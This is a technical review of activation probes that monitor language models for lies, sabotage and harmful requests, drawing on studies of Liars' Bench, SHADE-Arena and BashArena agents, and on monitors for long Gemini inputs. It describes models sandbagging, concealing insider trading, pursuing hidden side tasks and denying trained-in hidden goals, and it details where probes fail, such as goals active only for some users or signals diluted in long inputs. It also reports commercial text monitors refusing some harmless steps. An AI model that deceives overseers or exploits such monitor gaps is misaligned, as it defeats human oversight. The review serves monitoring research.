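WildGuardMix scores also partly measure agreement with one dataset's labels. The linear probe for Gemma at layer 40, with 5,377 parameters, scored slightly higher than GPT-4o mini (86.63) and well above o3-mini (82.03). The probe could learn this dataset's standard from about 69,000 examples, while the two older OpenAI models received only a general description of what to flag.

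Averaging over tokens may hide interactions from every probe in the comparison. Suppose two texts have two tokens each. In the first text, features $a$ and $b$ are both present on the first token, while in the second, $a$ is on the first token and $b$ is on the second. The average is one half for each feature in both texts, so no probe that reads only these averages can distinguish them. Multiplying $a$ by $b$ at each token before averaging would give one half for the first text and zero for the second. However, attention may already have combined the two features at some token and stored the result in a separate direction, and the average would then still contain it.

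Averaging activations across tokens can also hurt linear probes. Tillman and Mossing (2025) found in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* that averaging, after scaling each activation to the same length, was substantially worse than using only the last token. They worked with a version of GPT-4o on tasks that included detecting harassment and violence. McKenzie and colleagues got their best results from probes that give some tokens more weight than others. The small gains in *Beyond Linear Probes* were measured on averaged activations, so polynomial terms might help more or less when applied to individual tokens.

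Oldfield and colleagues didn't test small datasets, but they expect polynomial and neural-network probes trained on them to need stronger penalties on their weights to avoid overfitting. A developer building a deception probe may have only a few hundred examples, while the quadratic term for Gemma has 344,128 parameters to fit.

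## Probes tested on kinds of deception and harm they were not trained on

All the probes in Oldfield and colleagues' comparison scored 9 to 13 points lower on test prompts than on validation prompts. Adding polynomial terms changed the scores far less. Scores can fall much further when the new data contain a different kind of lie or harm. Either detecting the new cases requires products of features, or the probe learned the wrong weights from its training data.

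Many deception probes use a method from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. They compared a model's activations on the same true facts after honest and deceptive instructions. Their probe had AUROCs above 0.96 on tests where a model concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on an evaluation. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues note in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) that the probe also flagged some completely honest answers. Bajwa and Poesio used the same method on a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. Their probes were nearly perfect on new facts in the training format, but had AUROCs of only 0.57 to 0.72 on other datasets of deceptive answers.

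### A quadratic probe on four kinds of lie

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested whether a probe that can capture interactions transfers better. They trained a logistic regression and a quadratic version of the polynomial probe on the same examples, which included 1,000 from a collection of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. They then tested both on four sets from Liars' Bench, a benchmark of lies and honest answers written by open models:

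- In the convincing game, the model tries to convince the user of something false about itself, such as that it is human.
- In gender secret, a fine-tuned model knows the user's gender and denies knowing it.
- In harmful choice, the model gives a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question because the context is harmful, for example someone building a bioweapon.
- In denied knowledge, the model says it doesn't know the answer to a hazardous question, although it has answered correctly before.

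The table gives AUROCs for Mistral Small 3.1 24B. The first number in each cell is for a layer one fifth of the way through the model, and the second for a layer two thirds of the way through.

| Test set | Logistic regression | Quadratic | Linear, at a follow-up question | Linear, at a follow-up question, trained on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | 0.76, 0.84 | 0.66, 0.67 | 0.54, 0.55 | 1.00, 1.00 |
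| Gender secret | 0.40, 0.56 | 0.47, 0.38 | 0.43, 0.29 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Harmful choice | 0.64, 0.31 | 0.52, 0.38 | 0.47, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.82 |
| Denied knowledge | 0.14, 0.13 | 0.16, 0.12 | 0.42, 0.12 | 0.94, 0.95 |
| Average | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.93 |

The quadratic probe did worse than logistic regression on average. It scored higher in three of the eight comparisons, but it scored below 0.5 in all three.

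The last column is meant as a ceiling. For each test set, Moustafa and colleagues trained a new logistic regression on half of the examples and tested it on the other half. The ceiling probe reads the model's activations after the question "Was your last response deceptive?" and an answer of "No" that the researchers filled in. It averages 0.93, while the other follow-up probe, which reads the same position but was trained on other lies, averages 0.41. Both probes are linear, so the difference of 0.52 comes from the training data. Comparing the ceiling with the 0.47 in the logistic regression column would be misleading, because that probe reads different activations.

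This is good evidence that a linear probe can separate the two classes within each set. But a probe trained and tested on the same set can use any clue specific to that set, so a score of 1.00 doesn't show that it detects lying. The quadratic probe's failure also doesn't show that interactions are absent. If a feature's meaning depends on the context, even a probe that includes products of features can learn this only from data in which the context varies.

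Moustafa and colleagues repeated the comparison on Gemma 2 27B, using both ordinary activations and SAE features. The quadratic probe averaged 0.54, logistic regression 0.49 and the ceiling 0.77. Nearly all of the quadratic probe's advantage came from denied knowledge, where it scored 0.54 and 0.48 and logistic regression scored 0.35 and 0.31. Logistic regression tended to rank these examples in the wrong order, while the quadratic probe did about as well as guessing, so the improvement would not make it useful as a monitor. The benchmark's lies come from other models, including the newer Gemma 3, so Gemma 2 was apparently processing lies it had not generated, which may be why even the ceiling was low.

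Training on more varied lies didn't reliably help either. For logistic regression on Mistral, a mix of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations wasn't the best training data for any test set. Training on omissions alone worked best for denied knowledge at both depths, perhaps because withholding an answer is the closest of the three to denying that one knows it.

### Why some scores fall far below chance

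Moustafa and colleagues call the strongly reversed scores on denied knowledge "anti-transfer" and conclude that the model represents fabrications and false denials in opposite ways.

If so, lying and context interact, because the context reverses the sign of the signal. The deception probe's signal also reverses in the worked example with one feature held fixed, once the joint feature is stronger than the basic one. But this is an interpretation of the scores, and nobody has measured such a joint feature in these data. Al Zami and colleagues studied the same benchmark in more detail, and their results suggest a simpler explanation based on wording.

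In the denied-knowledge set for Llama 3.3 70B, 125 of the 139 lies are denials of knowing the answer, compared with only 135 of the 2,000 honest answers. Labeling every denial a lie therefore gives an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations. A probe that did the opposite, scoring all denials as honest and all other answers as lies, would have an AUROC of 0.084. An AUROC far below 0.5 on this set may therefore mean only that the probe responds to the wording of denials and scores them as more honest than other answers.

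Al Zami and colleagues also scored the set with 1,000 random directions at layer 40. The middle 95% of the AUROCs reached 0.926 at the upper end. A random direction and its reverse are equally likely, and reversing a direction turns an AUROC of 0.926 into 0.074, so the lower end should be near 0.07. A score of 0.13 in that model is therefore within the range for random directions. This is probably because denials and other answers differ so much that most directions separate them, with either group scoring higher.

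Scores also depend on the layer. A linear probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions scored 0.109 at layer 20 of Llama and 0.936 at layer 40. Even the layer 40 probe flagged none of the lies at the benchmark's threshold, which allows false alarms on 1% of ordinary answers. Depth can't fully explain the reversed scores, since Mistral's were just as reversed at the deeper layer.

To remove the effect of wording, Al Zami and colleagues kept only the answers that read exactly "I do not know the answer." This left 78 lies and 112 honest denials. The probe from layer 40 scored 0.779 on them, slightly above the top of the range for random directions, 0.733. But this probe's score wasn't reversed on the full set. Running the same test on a probe whose score is reversed would show whether any of the reversal remains when the wording is the same.

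They also built a direction for whether the model knows an answer. They took 60 questions that the model can answer and 60 that nobody can, such as unrecorded details of real places, and wrote the same denial after each one, so that the difference between the average activations depends on the questions and not on the words of the reply. This direction scored 0.793 on Llama's identical denials and 0.840 on Mistral's. It was barely better than random directions on Qwen 2.5 72B and no better on Gemma 3 27B, where only 34 lies were available. The true and false denials answer different questions, so differences in topic may account for some of the success. But at least two models seem to have a linearly readable signal that partly separates a false denial from an honest one.

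A reversed score can also depend on which of several apparently good directions a probe learns. In another part of the secret-bit study, Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B 14 different instructions to deceive rivals. For one instruction, Jayabahu compared two linear probes, one trained on conversations with allies under that instruction and the other on conversations with allies under a different instruction. Both were 100% accurate on new conversations with allies. On the same conversations with rivals, the first probe had an AUROC of 0.080 and the second 0.986. A direction that worked on rivals therefore existed, but no test on honest conversations could have shown which probe had learned it.

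### One linear probe for many kinds of lie

A more decisive test is to train one linear probe on many kinds of lie at once. If it fails where separate linear probes succeed, the signal depends on context in a way that a weighted sum can't capture. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) ran this test on Llama 3.3 70B in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*.

The study used true and false statements of five types: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and ethical judgements. A probe trained on any one type worked well on the other four. The same probes had AUROCs of only about 0.55 on two further kinds of lie. One was sycophantic lies, where the model abandons its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. The other was expectation-inverted lies, where the model is told to pretend to be a dishonest person. A true statement then counts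 as the lie, because it breaks the user's expectation. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lies had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five ordinary types.

However, a single linear probe trained on all the data did about as well on each set as the best probe for that set. A lie is a false statement in the ordinary sets but a true one in the inverted set, so the label is the XOR of falsehood and the instruction to be dishonest. A weighted sum of those two features alone can't rank both kinds of set correctly, so the model must already have computed some joint feature that a linear probe can read from the activations.

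The argument about what the probe can detect doesn't depend on whether a true statement by someone pretending to be dishonest counts as a lie, which is debatable. A more serious limitation is that Ying and colleagues tested the combined probe on new examples of the kinds of lie it was trained on. Its success shows that a single direction can detect all of those kinds, but not that it would detect others.

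Jayabahu observed a model computing such a combination partway through its layers. In this version of the game, the prompt gave the lengths of two queues and a rule for working out the secret bit, instead of stating it. For example, the rule might be that the bit is 1 if the first queue is shorter. The bit is the XOR of which queue is longer and the direction of the rule. In Gemma 2 9B, a linear probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals scored at chance up to layer 16, then rose to 1.000 in later layers. When trained on two of the four prompt templates, the probe scored 0.93 to 0.98 on the other two from layer 28 onwards. All four templates require the same comparison, so transfer between them is much easier than transfer to a new kind of lie.

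Ying and colleagues could also predict which probes would transfer by comparing the probes' weights. The ordinary cosine similarity between two probes explained 56% of the variation in AUROC on new sets. The model's activations have 8,192 entries but vary mostly along fewer than 100 directions, so two probes can differ greatly in ways that hardly affect their scores. A cosine similarity that weights each direction by how much the test data vary along it explained 98% of the variation in AUROC.

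This weakens an argument against a universal truth direction in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025). The paper found that most pairs of truth probes for different tasks had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and that probes transferred only between tasks whose directions aligned. But two probes trained separately can each mix a shared direction with whatever else helps on their own task, so a low cosine similarity between them doesn't rule out a shared direction.

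Context changes the direction in a model's activations that separates true from false. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) measured the difference between a model's activations for a true and a false completion, with and without relevant text in the prompt. Across four models, the directions with and without the text were almost perpendicular in early layers and most similar in the middle layers, though never identical. Text that contradicted what the model had learned in training changed the direction more than text that agreed with it. A probe trained without context may therefore be least reliable when the text in the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training.

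Chat training can also separate the directions. Ying and colleagues reported that probes trained on other kinds of truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of Llama 70B and 0.62 in the chat version.

A linear probe can fail because no direction separates true cases from false ones well. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) argues that transfer to harder tasks fails because true and false cases remain highly entangled in the activations. With one wording of the instructions, a linear probe for arithmetic statements scored only 0.59 on new examples of its own task. Different weights probably wouldn't help in that case, but a non-linear probe or another layer might, unless the model can't tell which statements are true.

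### Harmful prompts and the form of a request

Probes for harmful requests also fail on kinds of data they were not trained on, and control experiments show some of what the probes learned instead. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained support vector machines, another standard type of classifier, on the last token's activation in seven models. Each training set combined harmless prompts from one collection with harmful prompts from another. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same two collections.

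Wang and colleagues report that accuracy fell by 15 to 99 points on collections the probes were not trained on. Their detailed results show losses of 4 to 21 points on the harmless prompts in Dolly and 56 to 99 points on the harmful prompts in HarmBench and AdvBench. Each of these collections contains only one class, so a badly placed threshold could cause part of the loss. It can't explain all of it, because a probe whose threshold was merely too strict would still flag harmful prompts more often than harmless ones. Six of the seven probes trained on ForbiddenQuestions, another harmful collection, flagged a smaller share of HarmBench than of Dolly. The probe for Gemma 3 27B flagged none of the harmful prompts and about 10% of the harmless ones.

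Wang and colleagues tested what the probes had learned by having GPT-4o replace the dangerous words in harmful prompts while keeping the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". GPT-4o then rephrased these harmless prompts to change their form as well. The table shows the accuracy of probes trained on AdvBench's harmful prompts. The correct label is "harmful" in the first column of results and "harmless" in the other two.

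| Model | Original prompts | Harmless words, same form | Harmless words, new form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The probes classified about three quarters of the harmless bread-style prompts as harmful, and most of these errors disappeared when the form of the prompts changed. The probes had largely learned the phrasing of harmful requests. They also flagged 40–80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

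Another control was a simple classifier that used only the words and short phrases in a prompt, not activations. It was 84–100% accurate within the training collections, so a classifier can reach that accuracy on this data without any understanding of harm. This doesn't prove that the probes relied on the same words and phrases.

A harmful request usually combines a request for instructions with a dangerous subject, so the label is close to an AND of the two. The training data apparently contained few harmless prompts phrased like the harmful ones, so phrasing alone was enough to tell them apart. Even a probe that can multiply features could fit such data without learning the AND. Wang and colleagues' results for Gemma 3 4B fit this explanation. Logistic regression and a small neural network were both 99% accurate on the original prompts, but all the classifiers fell to about 23–30% on harmless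 prompts with the same form. After rephrasing, the neural network recovered somewhat more than the support vector machine, reaching 90.2% against 82.7%.

When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether prompts were safe, the models answered correctly for 96.5–100% of the prompts in each collection. This makes it less likely that the models lacked the concept of harm. But the question changes the activations, so the same information may not be present when the models aren't asked.

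Oldfield and colleagues' results show that a linear probe can do much better with different training data. Their probe for Gemma 3 27B flagged 99% of HarmBench, while Wang and colleagues' two probes for the same model flagged 16.5% and 0%. All three probes are linear, so non-linearity does not explain the gap. Oldfield and colleagues had tens of thousands of training prompts, while Wang and colleagues used at most 500 from each collection. The studies also used different layers and different ways of combining tokens, so the training data may not account for the whole gap.

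### Matching the training data to the lie

Natarajan and colleagues kept Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' linear probe and changed the instructions used to train it. Across 2,000 probes for Gemma 2 9B, the choice of honest and deceptive instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the choice of facts.

They wrote a pair of instructions for each of 16 types of deception, such as concealment, exaggeration and lying under pressure, and 34 more pairs that phrased honesty and dishonesty in other ways. On ten sets of deceptive answers, the original instructions gave an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single pair, chosen on separate examples, gave 0.721. Choosing the best of the 16 types for each set gave 0.797.

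The larger gain is overstated because the researchers picked each winning probe using the same test scores that measured the gain. The probe that did best on half of a test set was also the best of the 16 on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance, so the best probe does depend partly on the set. The researchers also generated a test set for each type of deception, to see whether knowing the type in advance is enough to choose a good probe. The probe matched to the type beat the original in 12 of 16 cases, but was among the three best in only eight.

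The largest improvement was on a set where the model has an incentive to say something it knows is false. The original probe scored 0.374 on this set, and the probe for lying under pressure scored 0.697. In one example, the model was told to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company, and the original probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that this probe responds to whether an answer suits the role. The same ambiguity arose in Jayabahu's game, where the probe followed the answer the model was supposed to give instead of the true one.

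Linear probes trained directly on examples from each set scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Matching the type of deception closes only about a third of the gap to those scores, even using the optimistic estimate of the gain, and it requires a developer to know which type to expect.

### Restricting the directions a probe can use

Another approach limits the probe to a few directions chosen to exclude accidental clues. The result is still a linear probe on the original activation.

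In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) had Llama 3.2 3B play eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower, and answer the same questions in each role. They averaged the activations for each character and found the three directions along which the averages varied most. They then trained probes on only the activations' projections onto these three directions. For deception and for sycophancy, this improved results on most combinations of training set and new test set, although some probes did worse on new examples from the dataset they were trained on.

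The method did not transfer directly to a larger model. Al Zami and colleagues rebuilt it for Llama 3.3 70B, training probes on one set of lies and testing them on the others. Probes on the full activation averaged 0.732, while probes on the three projections averaged only 0.639.

A simpler use of the same role-play worked better. The difference between the average deceptive character and the average honest one, used directly as a probe without any labelled lies, averaged 0.832. Adding ten characters who deny knowledge, or who honestly report what they do or don't know, raised this to 0.916. About one in six random additions of characters improved a comparable direction by as much, so the gain may not have come from choosing these ten. On Qwen 2.5 72B, the extended version scored 0.453, worse than the 0.559 for ordinary probes. With denied knowledge left out, an ordinary probe trained on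 all the other sets together scored 0.915 on Llama, close to the 0.917 for the extended role-play direction.

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, chose directions from the training data instead. They trained probes for Llama 3.1 8B on role-play scenarios and tested them on insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). They began with the top 100 principal components, the directions along which the training activations varied most.

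They checked whether a good subset of components existed by adding components one at a time, keeping whichever most improved the score on labelled examples from the new set. The probe's weights still came only from the role-play data. They then tried to choose components without using labelled examples from the new set. A language model read the texts that scored highest and lowest on each component, described how they differed and rated how well that difference should carry over to other situations. Nineteen components got the top rating twice.

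| Test set | Full activation | 19 components chosen from descriptions | Components chosen with test labels | Probe trained on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report about insider trading | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 | 0.936 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 | 0.869 |

With the right 13 to 15 components, a linear probe trained only on role-play performed almost as well as one trained on the new set. A linear probe could therefore read the signal, and the role-play data contained enough information to weight it correctly, but the ordinary probe relied on other components. Choosing the components that the ordinary probe used most heavily worked no better than using the full activation.

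Finding those components without labels is harder. The descriptions recovered 78% of the possible gain for insider trading but only 25% for sandbagging. On a third set, where the model denies insider trading when questioned, the ordinary probe already scored 0.874, so there was little to gain. These results all come from one layer of one model and one training set.

### When the monitored model changes

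A probe can also become outdated when a developer updates the model. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found that linear probes lost at least 0.05 AUROC in 43–54% of cases after fine-tuning, but in under 4% after quantization, which stores the model's weights less precisely. Retraining the linear probes recovered most of the loss. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that even on models fine-tuned against a probe, new linear probes for harmfulness worked almost as well as probes did before the fine-tuning.

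## Monitoring agents and deployed models with larger probes

Small probes trained on one kind of lie often fail on another, usually because of their training data. Hollinsworth and colleagues, at the research non-profit FAR.AI, tried to fix this with far more data and larger probes. Their FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings) dataset has 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, and half of the transcripts end in a knowing falsehood. They trained four kinds of probe on it, from a linear one to a small transformer, and tested them on agents with hidden tasks. Because all four had the same training data and tests, comparing them gives a rough idea of how much a linear probe misses in this kind of monitoring.

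### Training data in which the label is an interaction

About three quarters of the transcripts are an existing conversation followed by a question about it, such as "Did you answer accurately?", and a "Yes" or "No" reply. The reply is a lie if it is "Yes" after a false answer or "No" after an honest one, and honest otherwise. The data contain all four combinations, so the label is an XOR of whether the first answer was honest and whether the reply is "Yes". A linear probe can therefore succeed only if the model has already combined the two.

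The same reasoning applies to the tests on agents, which use the difference between the probe's scores for the two replies. If a linear probe's score were the sum of an effect of the agent's past behaviour and an effect of the reply, the first effect would cancel, and the difference would be the same for honest and dishonest agents. (The linear probes' scores are converted to probabilities before they are subtracted, which could leave a small gap between the two kinds of agent.) A linear probe that does well on this test is therefore using a joint feature that the model has computed.

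Most of the remaining transcripts come from models that the researchers instructed or pressured to lie, or that were playing deception games. A few cover special cases, such as misreporting a tool's output. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong. Only 5.5% of the transcripts contain written reasoning, and models other than the monitored ones wrote nearly all of them.

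### Four ways to combine activations

All four probes use activations from the same six layers, spread between 30% and 90% of the way through the model.

The linear ensemble applies a separate logistic regression to the last token's activation at each of six layers and averages the six probabilities. The neural-network ensemble does the same, but each layer's classifier has 256 hidden units, so it can respond to products of entries within one layer's activation, though not to products of entries from different layers.

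The covariance probe adapts a method from Goodfire's *Covariance-based Sequence Pooling*. At each token, it joins the six activations into one long vector and reduces this to 64 weighted sums, $g_t$. It then measures how each pair of these numbers varies together over the $n$ tokens:

$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_t (g_t - \bar g)(g_t - \bar g)^\top,$$

where $\bar g$ is the average of $g_t$. After taking a matrix square root of a slightly smoothed $C$, the probe computes 256 learned combinations of its entries and adds them, with learned weights, to a separate set of averages. Apart from the correction for the average, each product involves two numbers from the same token, but these can come from different layers.

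The covariance keeps information that averaging loses. In the earlier example of two texts with the same averages, the covariance of $a$ and $b$ is 1/4 when they share a token and −1/4 when they don't. Goodfire, an interpretability company, developed the method for DNA models, where a protein may bind only if a certain sequence and a certain shape occur at the same place. The tests so far are small and don't include language models.

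The axial probe is a transformer with about 7 to 8 million parameters for most of the models tested. It reduces each activation to 256 numbers and then applies four rounds of attention, which let it combine almost any of its inputs. In each round, every token first takes in information from earlier tokens at the same layer, and then the six layers at each token exchange information.

Even the covariance and axial probes read only the last question and its reply. In the agent tests, they don't read the activations from the sabotage itself, so the agent's attention has to carry the relevant information forward to the question.

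### Detecting hidden side tasks

The main test uses 14 scenarios from SHADE-Arena, a benchmark for sabotage by agents. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to repay friends after a holiday, and a hidden instruction leads it to also send 5,000 to another account. Hollinsworth and colleagues ran nine models as agents, with about 700 runs each. After every step they asked, "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" Every step from the start of the side task onwards counts as positive, because the honest answer is then "Yes".

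The probes did much worse on the smallest model of each family. On the larger models, the four probes' AUROCs were within 0.05 of each other, except on Kimi K3, a large Chinese open-weight model. There the linear ensemble scored 0.89, the neural-network ensemble 0.94, and the covariance and axial probes both 0.98.

The gap on Kimi K3 was wider in BashArena, a set of system-administration tasks. The covariance and axial probes scored 0.97 to 0.99 on each of the three questions the researchers asked, while the linear and neural-network ensembles scored 0.73 to 0.85. The gap doesn't seem to be caused by Kimi K3 keeping its earlier reasoning in its context. When the researchers kept the reasoning for another family of models, Nemotron-3, the covariance and axial probes still had no advantage.

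### What non-linearity and wider reading add

On Kimi K3 in SHADE-Arena, allowing non-linearity within one activation adds 0.05 to the AUROC, and combining several tokens and layers adds another 0.04. In BashArena, combining tokens and layers adds at least 0.12. On the other large models in SHADE-Arena, both changes together add at most 0.05. The number of parameters doesn't explain the difference between the neural-network ensemble and the covariance probe on Kimi K3, since the ensemble has 11.0 million and the covariance probe has 5.5 million.

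These estimates are rough. The researchers chose the training settings on a different model, Qwen3.5-397B. Better settings for Kimi K3 raised the neural network's AUROC on held-out FIBS transcripts from 0.917 to 0.946, so 0.05 may understate what non-linearity within an activation can add. But the linear probes did best at the highest learning rate tried and were still improving, so they may be undertrained.

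Undertraining a linear probe can make the gain from a larger probe look much bigger than it is. Kramár and colleagues tested probes on a range of ordinary classification tasks, and their linear probe had a median AUROC of only 0.814, though logistic regression from earlier work had scored 0.944 on the same tasks. They attribute the lower score to training settings tuned for much larger probes. Their best probes scored 0.975, so the apparent gain from a larger probe is 0.16 over their own linear probe and 0.03 over the earlier logistic regression.

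The wording of the question also affects the results. Asking Kimi K3 about "a hidden side task", rather than about anything the user did not request, changed the linear ensemble's AUROC in SHADE-Arena by 0.06, slightly more than the neural network's advantage.

The covariance and axial probes have not been compared with a linear probe that reads all six layers and several tokens together. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether they do better because they multiply quantities across layers and tokens or because they have more activations to weight. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ has a probe of roughly this kind, which takes a weighted sum of activations from many layers, but it is used to detect dangerous requests.

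AUROC also hides large differences at the thresholds a monitor would use. This table gives the share of positive steps that each probe caught in SHADE-Arena at a 1% false-alarm rate.

| Agent | Linear | Neural network | Covariance | Axial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 Nano | 18.7% | 23.2% | 3.2% | 9.0% |
| Nemotron-3 Super | 16.1% | 28.6% | 32.9% | 38.6% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 45.6% | 39.2% | 29.1% | 29.9% |
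| Kimi K3 | 16.4% | 30.5% | 64.5% | 61.2% |

The linear ensemble caught the most on Nemotron-3 Ultra but a quarter as much as the covariance probe on Kimi K3. On Qwen3.5-397B, the covariance probe caught 73.0% and the axial probe 50.3%, though their AUROCs were within 0.05 of each other. No design was best for every agent, so a developer would have to test several designs on the model they want to monitor.

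Honest runs of Qwen3.5-397B averaged about 31 steps. At a 1% false-alarm rate per step, about 27% of these runs would have at least one false alarm if false alarms were independent. False alarms probably cluster within runs, which would lower this figure, but Hollinsworth and colleagues say that false positives may be a problem in deployment.

### More data, and the comparison with text monitors

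More training data helped the linear probes only slightly. Training on all 152,980 transcripts instead of 39,000 raised the linear ensemble's AUROC in SHADE-Arena by 0.003 to 0.007 on the three largest agents, and the axial probe's by 0.004 to 0.026. The neural-network ensemble gained 0.175 on Kimi K3 but at most 0.006 on the other two, which suggests that its training on Kimi K3 was unreliable.

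Drawing 39,000 transcripts from 28 sources instead of 14 changed the average AUROC by at most 0.005. The 14-source mixture may already have been varied enough, or the extra sources may not have resembled sabotage.

The best probes also did better than language models that read the agent's actions. On the same BashArena steps, at a 1% false-alarm rate, the covariance probe caught 73% for Qwen3.5-397B, 66% for Nemotron-3 Ultra and 92% for Kimi K3, compared with 35%, 51% and 48% for Claude Haiku 5.5. The AUROCs were much closer: 0.980 and 0.976 for Qwen3.5-397B.

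This comparison favours the probes in two ways. The text monitors saw neither the agent's reasoning nor the system message that assigned the side task, whereas the agent had that message in its context. Commercial monitors also refused some requests, and the researchers counted each refusal as the highest possible suspicion. Claude Opus 5.5 refused about 5% of the harmless steps, so no threshold could bring its false alarm rate down to 1%. These tests don't show how well a probe would detect a harmful plan that an agent developed by itself, without such a message in its context.

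### Lies that the transcript doesn't reveal

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested falsehoods that a reader can't identify from the conversation. They used eight versions of Qwen3.6 27B, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. For example, one invents citations when asked about AI safety, and another answers maths questions wrongly in English but correctly in Spanish. The probe had to distinguish a model's false denial of its own goal from its honest denial of a goal it doesn't have.

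Larger probes had almost no advantage here. The median AUROC across the eight models was 0.90 for the linear ensemble, 0.89 for the neural network, 0.90 for the covariance probe, and 0.91 for the axial probe. Asking the model whether it had responded truthfully, and comparing its log-probabilities for the two answers, also gave 0.91. At a 2% false-alarm rate, the axial probe caught between 5% and 94% of the lies, depending on the model.

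The test includes only lies where the model's written reasoning revealed the goal, though the researchers removed that reasoning before applying the probes. Lies that the model didn't reason about may be harder to detect.

The probe did worst on the model that fails at maths in English, with an axial AUROC of 0.63. When the researchers had the model answer a maths question beforehand, so that the conversation contained an example of the behaviour, the AUROC rose to 0.93. The probe could detect this lie, but apparently only once the context showed the model its own behaviour. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not have believed it had the goal before then. Its training may also have taught it to think "I am trained to do this" instead of "I do this".

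In another test on politically sensitive questions, models developed in China sometimes gave answers that a judge model rated as false. All four probes had AUROCs of at least 0.98 except on the smallest model. But at a threshold chosen on FIBS, the linear ensemble caught only 17% of Kimi K3's false answers and the neural-network ensemble 43%, while the covariance and axial probes caught all of them. None of the four flagged an honest answer. The linear ensemble missed so many mostly because of its threshold, which a few labelled examples from the new setting could probably have corrected.

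### A goal that depends on the customer

The eighth model was built to have its goal only when a line in the system prompt identifies the user as an enterprise customer rather than a free-tier user. It then steers questions about GPUs towards Bird Labs, a fictional cloud provider. It did so on 158 of 159 test questions for enterprise customers and on none of 159 for free-tier users. It tells both groups that it has no hidden goal.

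For enterprise customers, the axial probe separated the false denials from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.997 and caught 94% of the false ones at a 2% false-alarm rate. The linear ensemble's AUROC also rounded to 1.00, so this result doesn't depend on a larger probe. For free users, the axial probe's AUROC fell to 0.745, and it flagged only 2% of the denials.

The probe is trained to detect only knowing falsehoods, so this is a miss only if the model believes its denial is false. During training, the researchers kept the model's behaviour for free users close to that of the original model, which has no such goal. They also trained it to reveal the goal when given a password, and this worked 99 times out of 100 for enterprise customers and once out of 100 for free users. If belief means what the model acts on in a given context, the denial to a free user is true, and the probe is right not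 to flag it.

In the one success with the password, the model recited the Bird Labs instructions to a free user, so the information is still in its weights and the model can occasionally reveal it. The AUROC of 0.745 might reflect a weak trace of that information in the activations, or only a difference in topic, since the two groups of denials answer different questions. Running the original model on the same conversations would help distinguish these explanations. If its activations gave a similar AUROC, the difference in topic would be the likelier one.

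The distinction doesn't help a developer auditing the model. An audit that used only free-tier conversations would raise almost no alarms about a model that misleads every enterprise customer. A richer probe wouldn't fix this if the activations contain no sign of the goal in those conversations. Hollinsworth and colleagues similarly conclude that a probe may detect nothing while the part of a model's character that schemes is inactive. Monitoring during use has an advantage over testing before release because the probe is running when the goal becomes active.

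### Long inputs to Gemini

Google DeepMind's probes for cyberattack requests have a different problem, the length of the input. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts, but users can give Gemini up to about a million tokens, so a harmful request may be only a tiny part of the text.

Suppose 100 harmful tokens score 10 each and all other tokens score −1. The average is 4.5 in a prompt of 200 tokens, but about −1 in one of 900,000, the same as for a harmless prompt. Taking the highest score avoids this, since it is 10 in both prompts, but it creates more false alarms. If each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, the chance of flagging a harmless prompt rises from 0.02% at 200 tokens to 59% at 900,000.

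EleutherAI's *attention probes* offer something in between, by learning which tokens to weight most. In the simplest version, with learned vectors $q$ and $v$, the score is

$$s = \frac{\sum_t e^{q\cdot x_t}\,(v\cdot x_t)}{\sum_t e^{q\cdot x_t}}.$$

For a text of one token, this is the linear score $v \cdot x$, so the probe is non-linear only in how it combines tokens. Learned weights don't fully prevent dilution. If each harmful token in the example above gets 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary one, the harmful tokens have 99.9% of the total weight in the short prompt but only 10% in the long one.

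The Gemini team therefore computed the weighted average within windows of ten tokens and used the highest average. Their attention probes first pass each activation through a small neural network, so the probes are also non-linear within each activation. The table compares these probes with linear ones and with Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
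|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, ten-token windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

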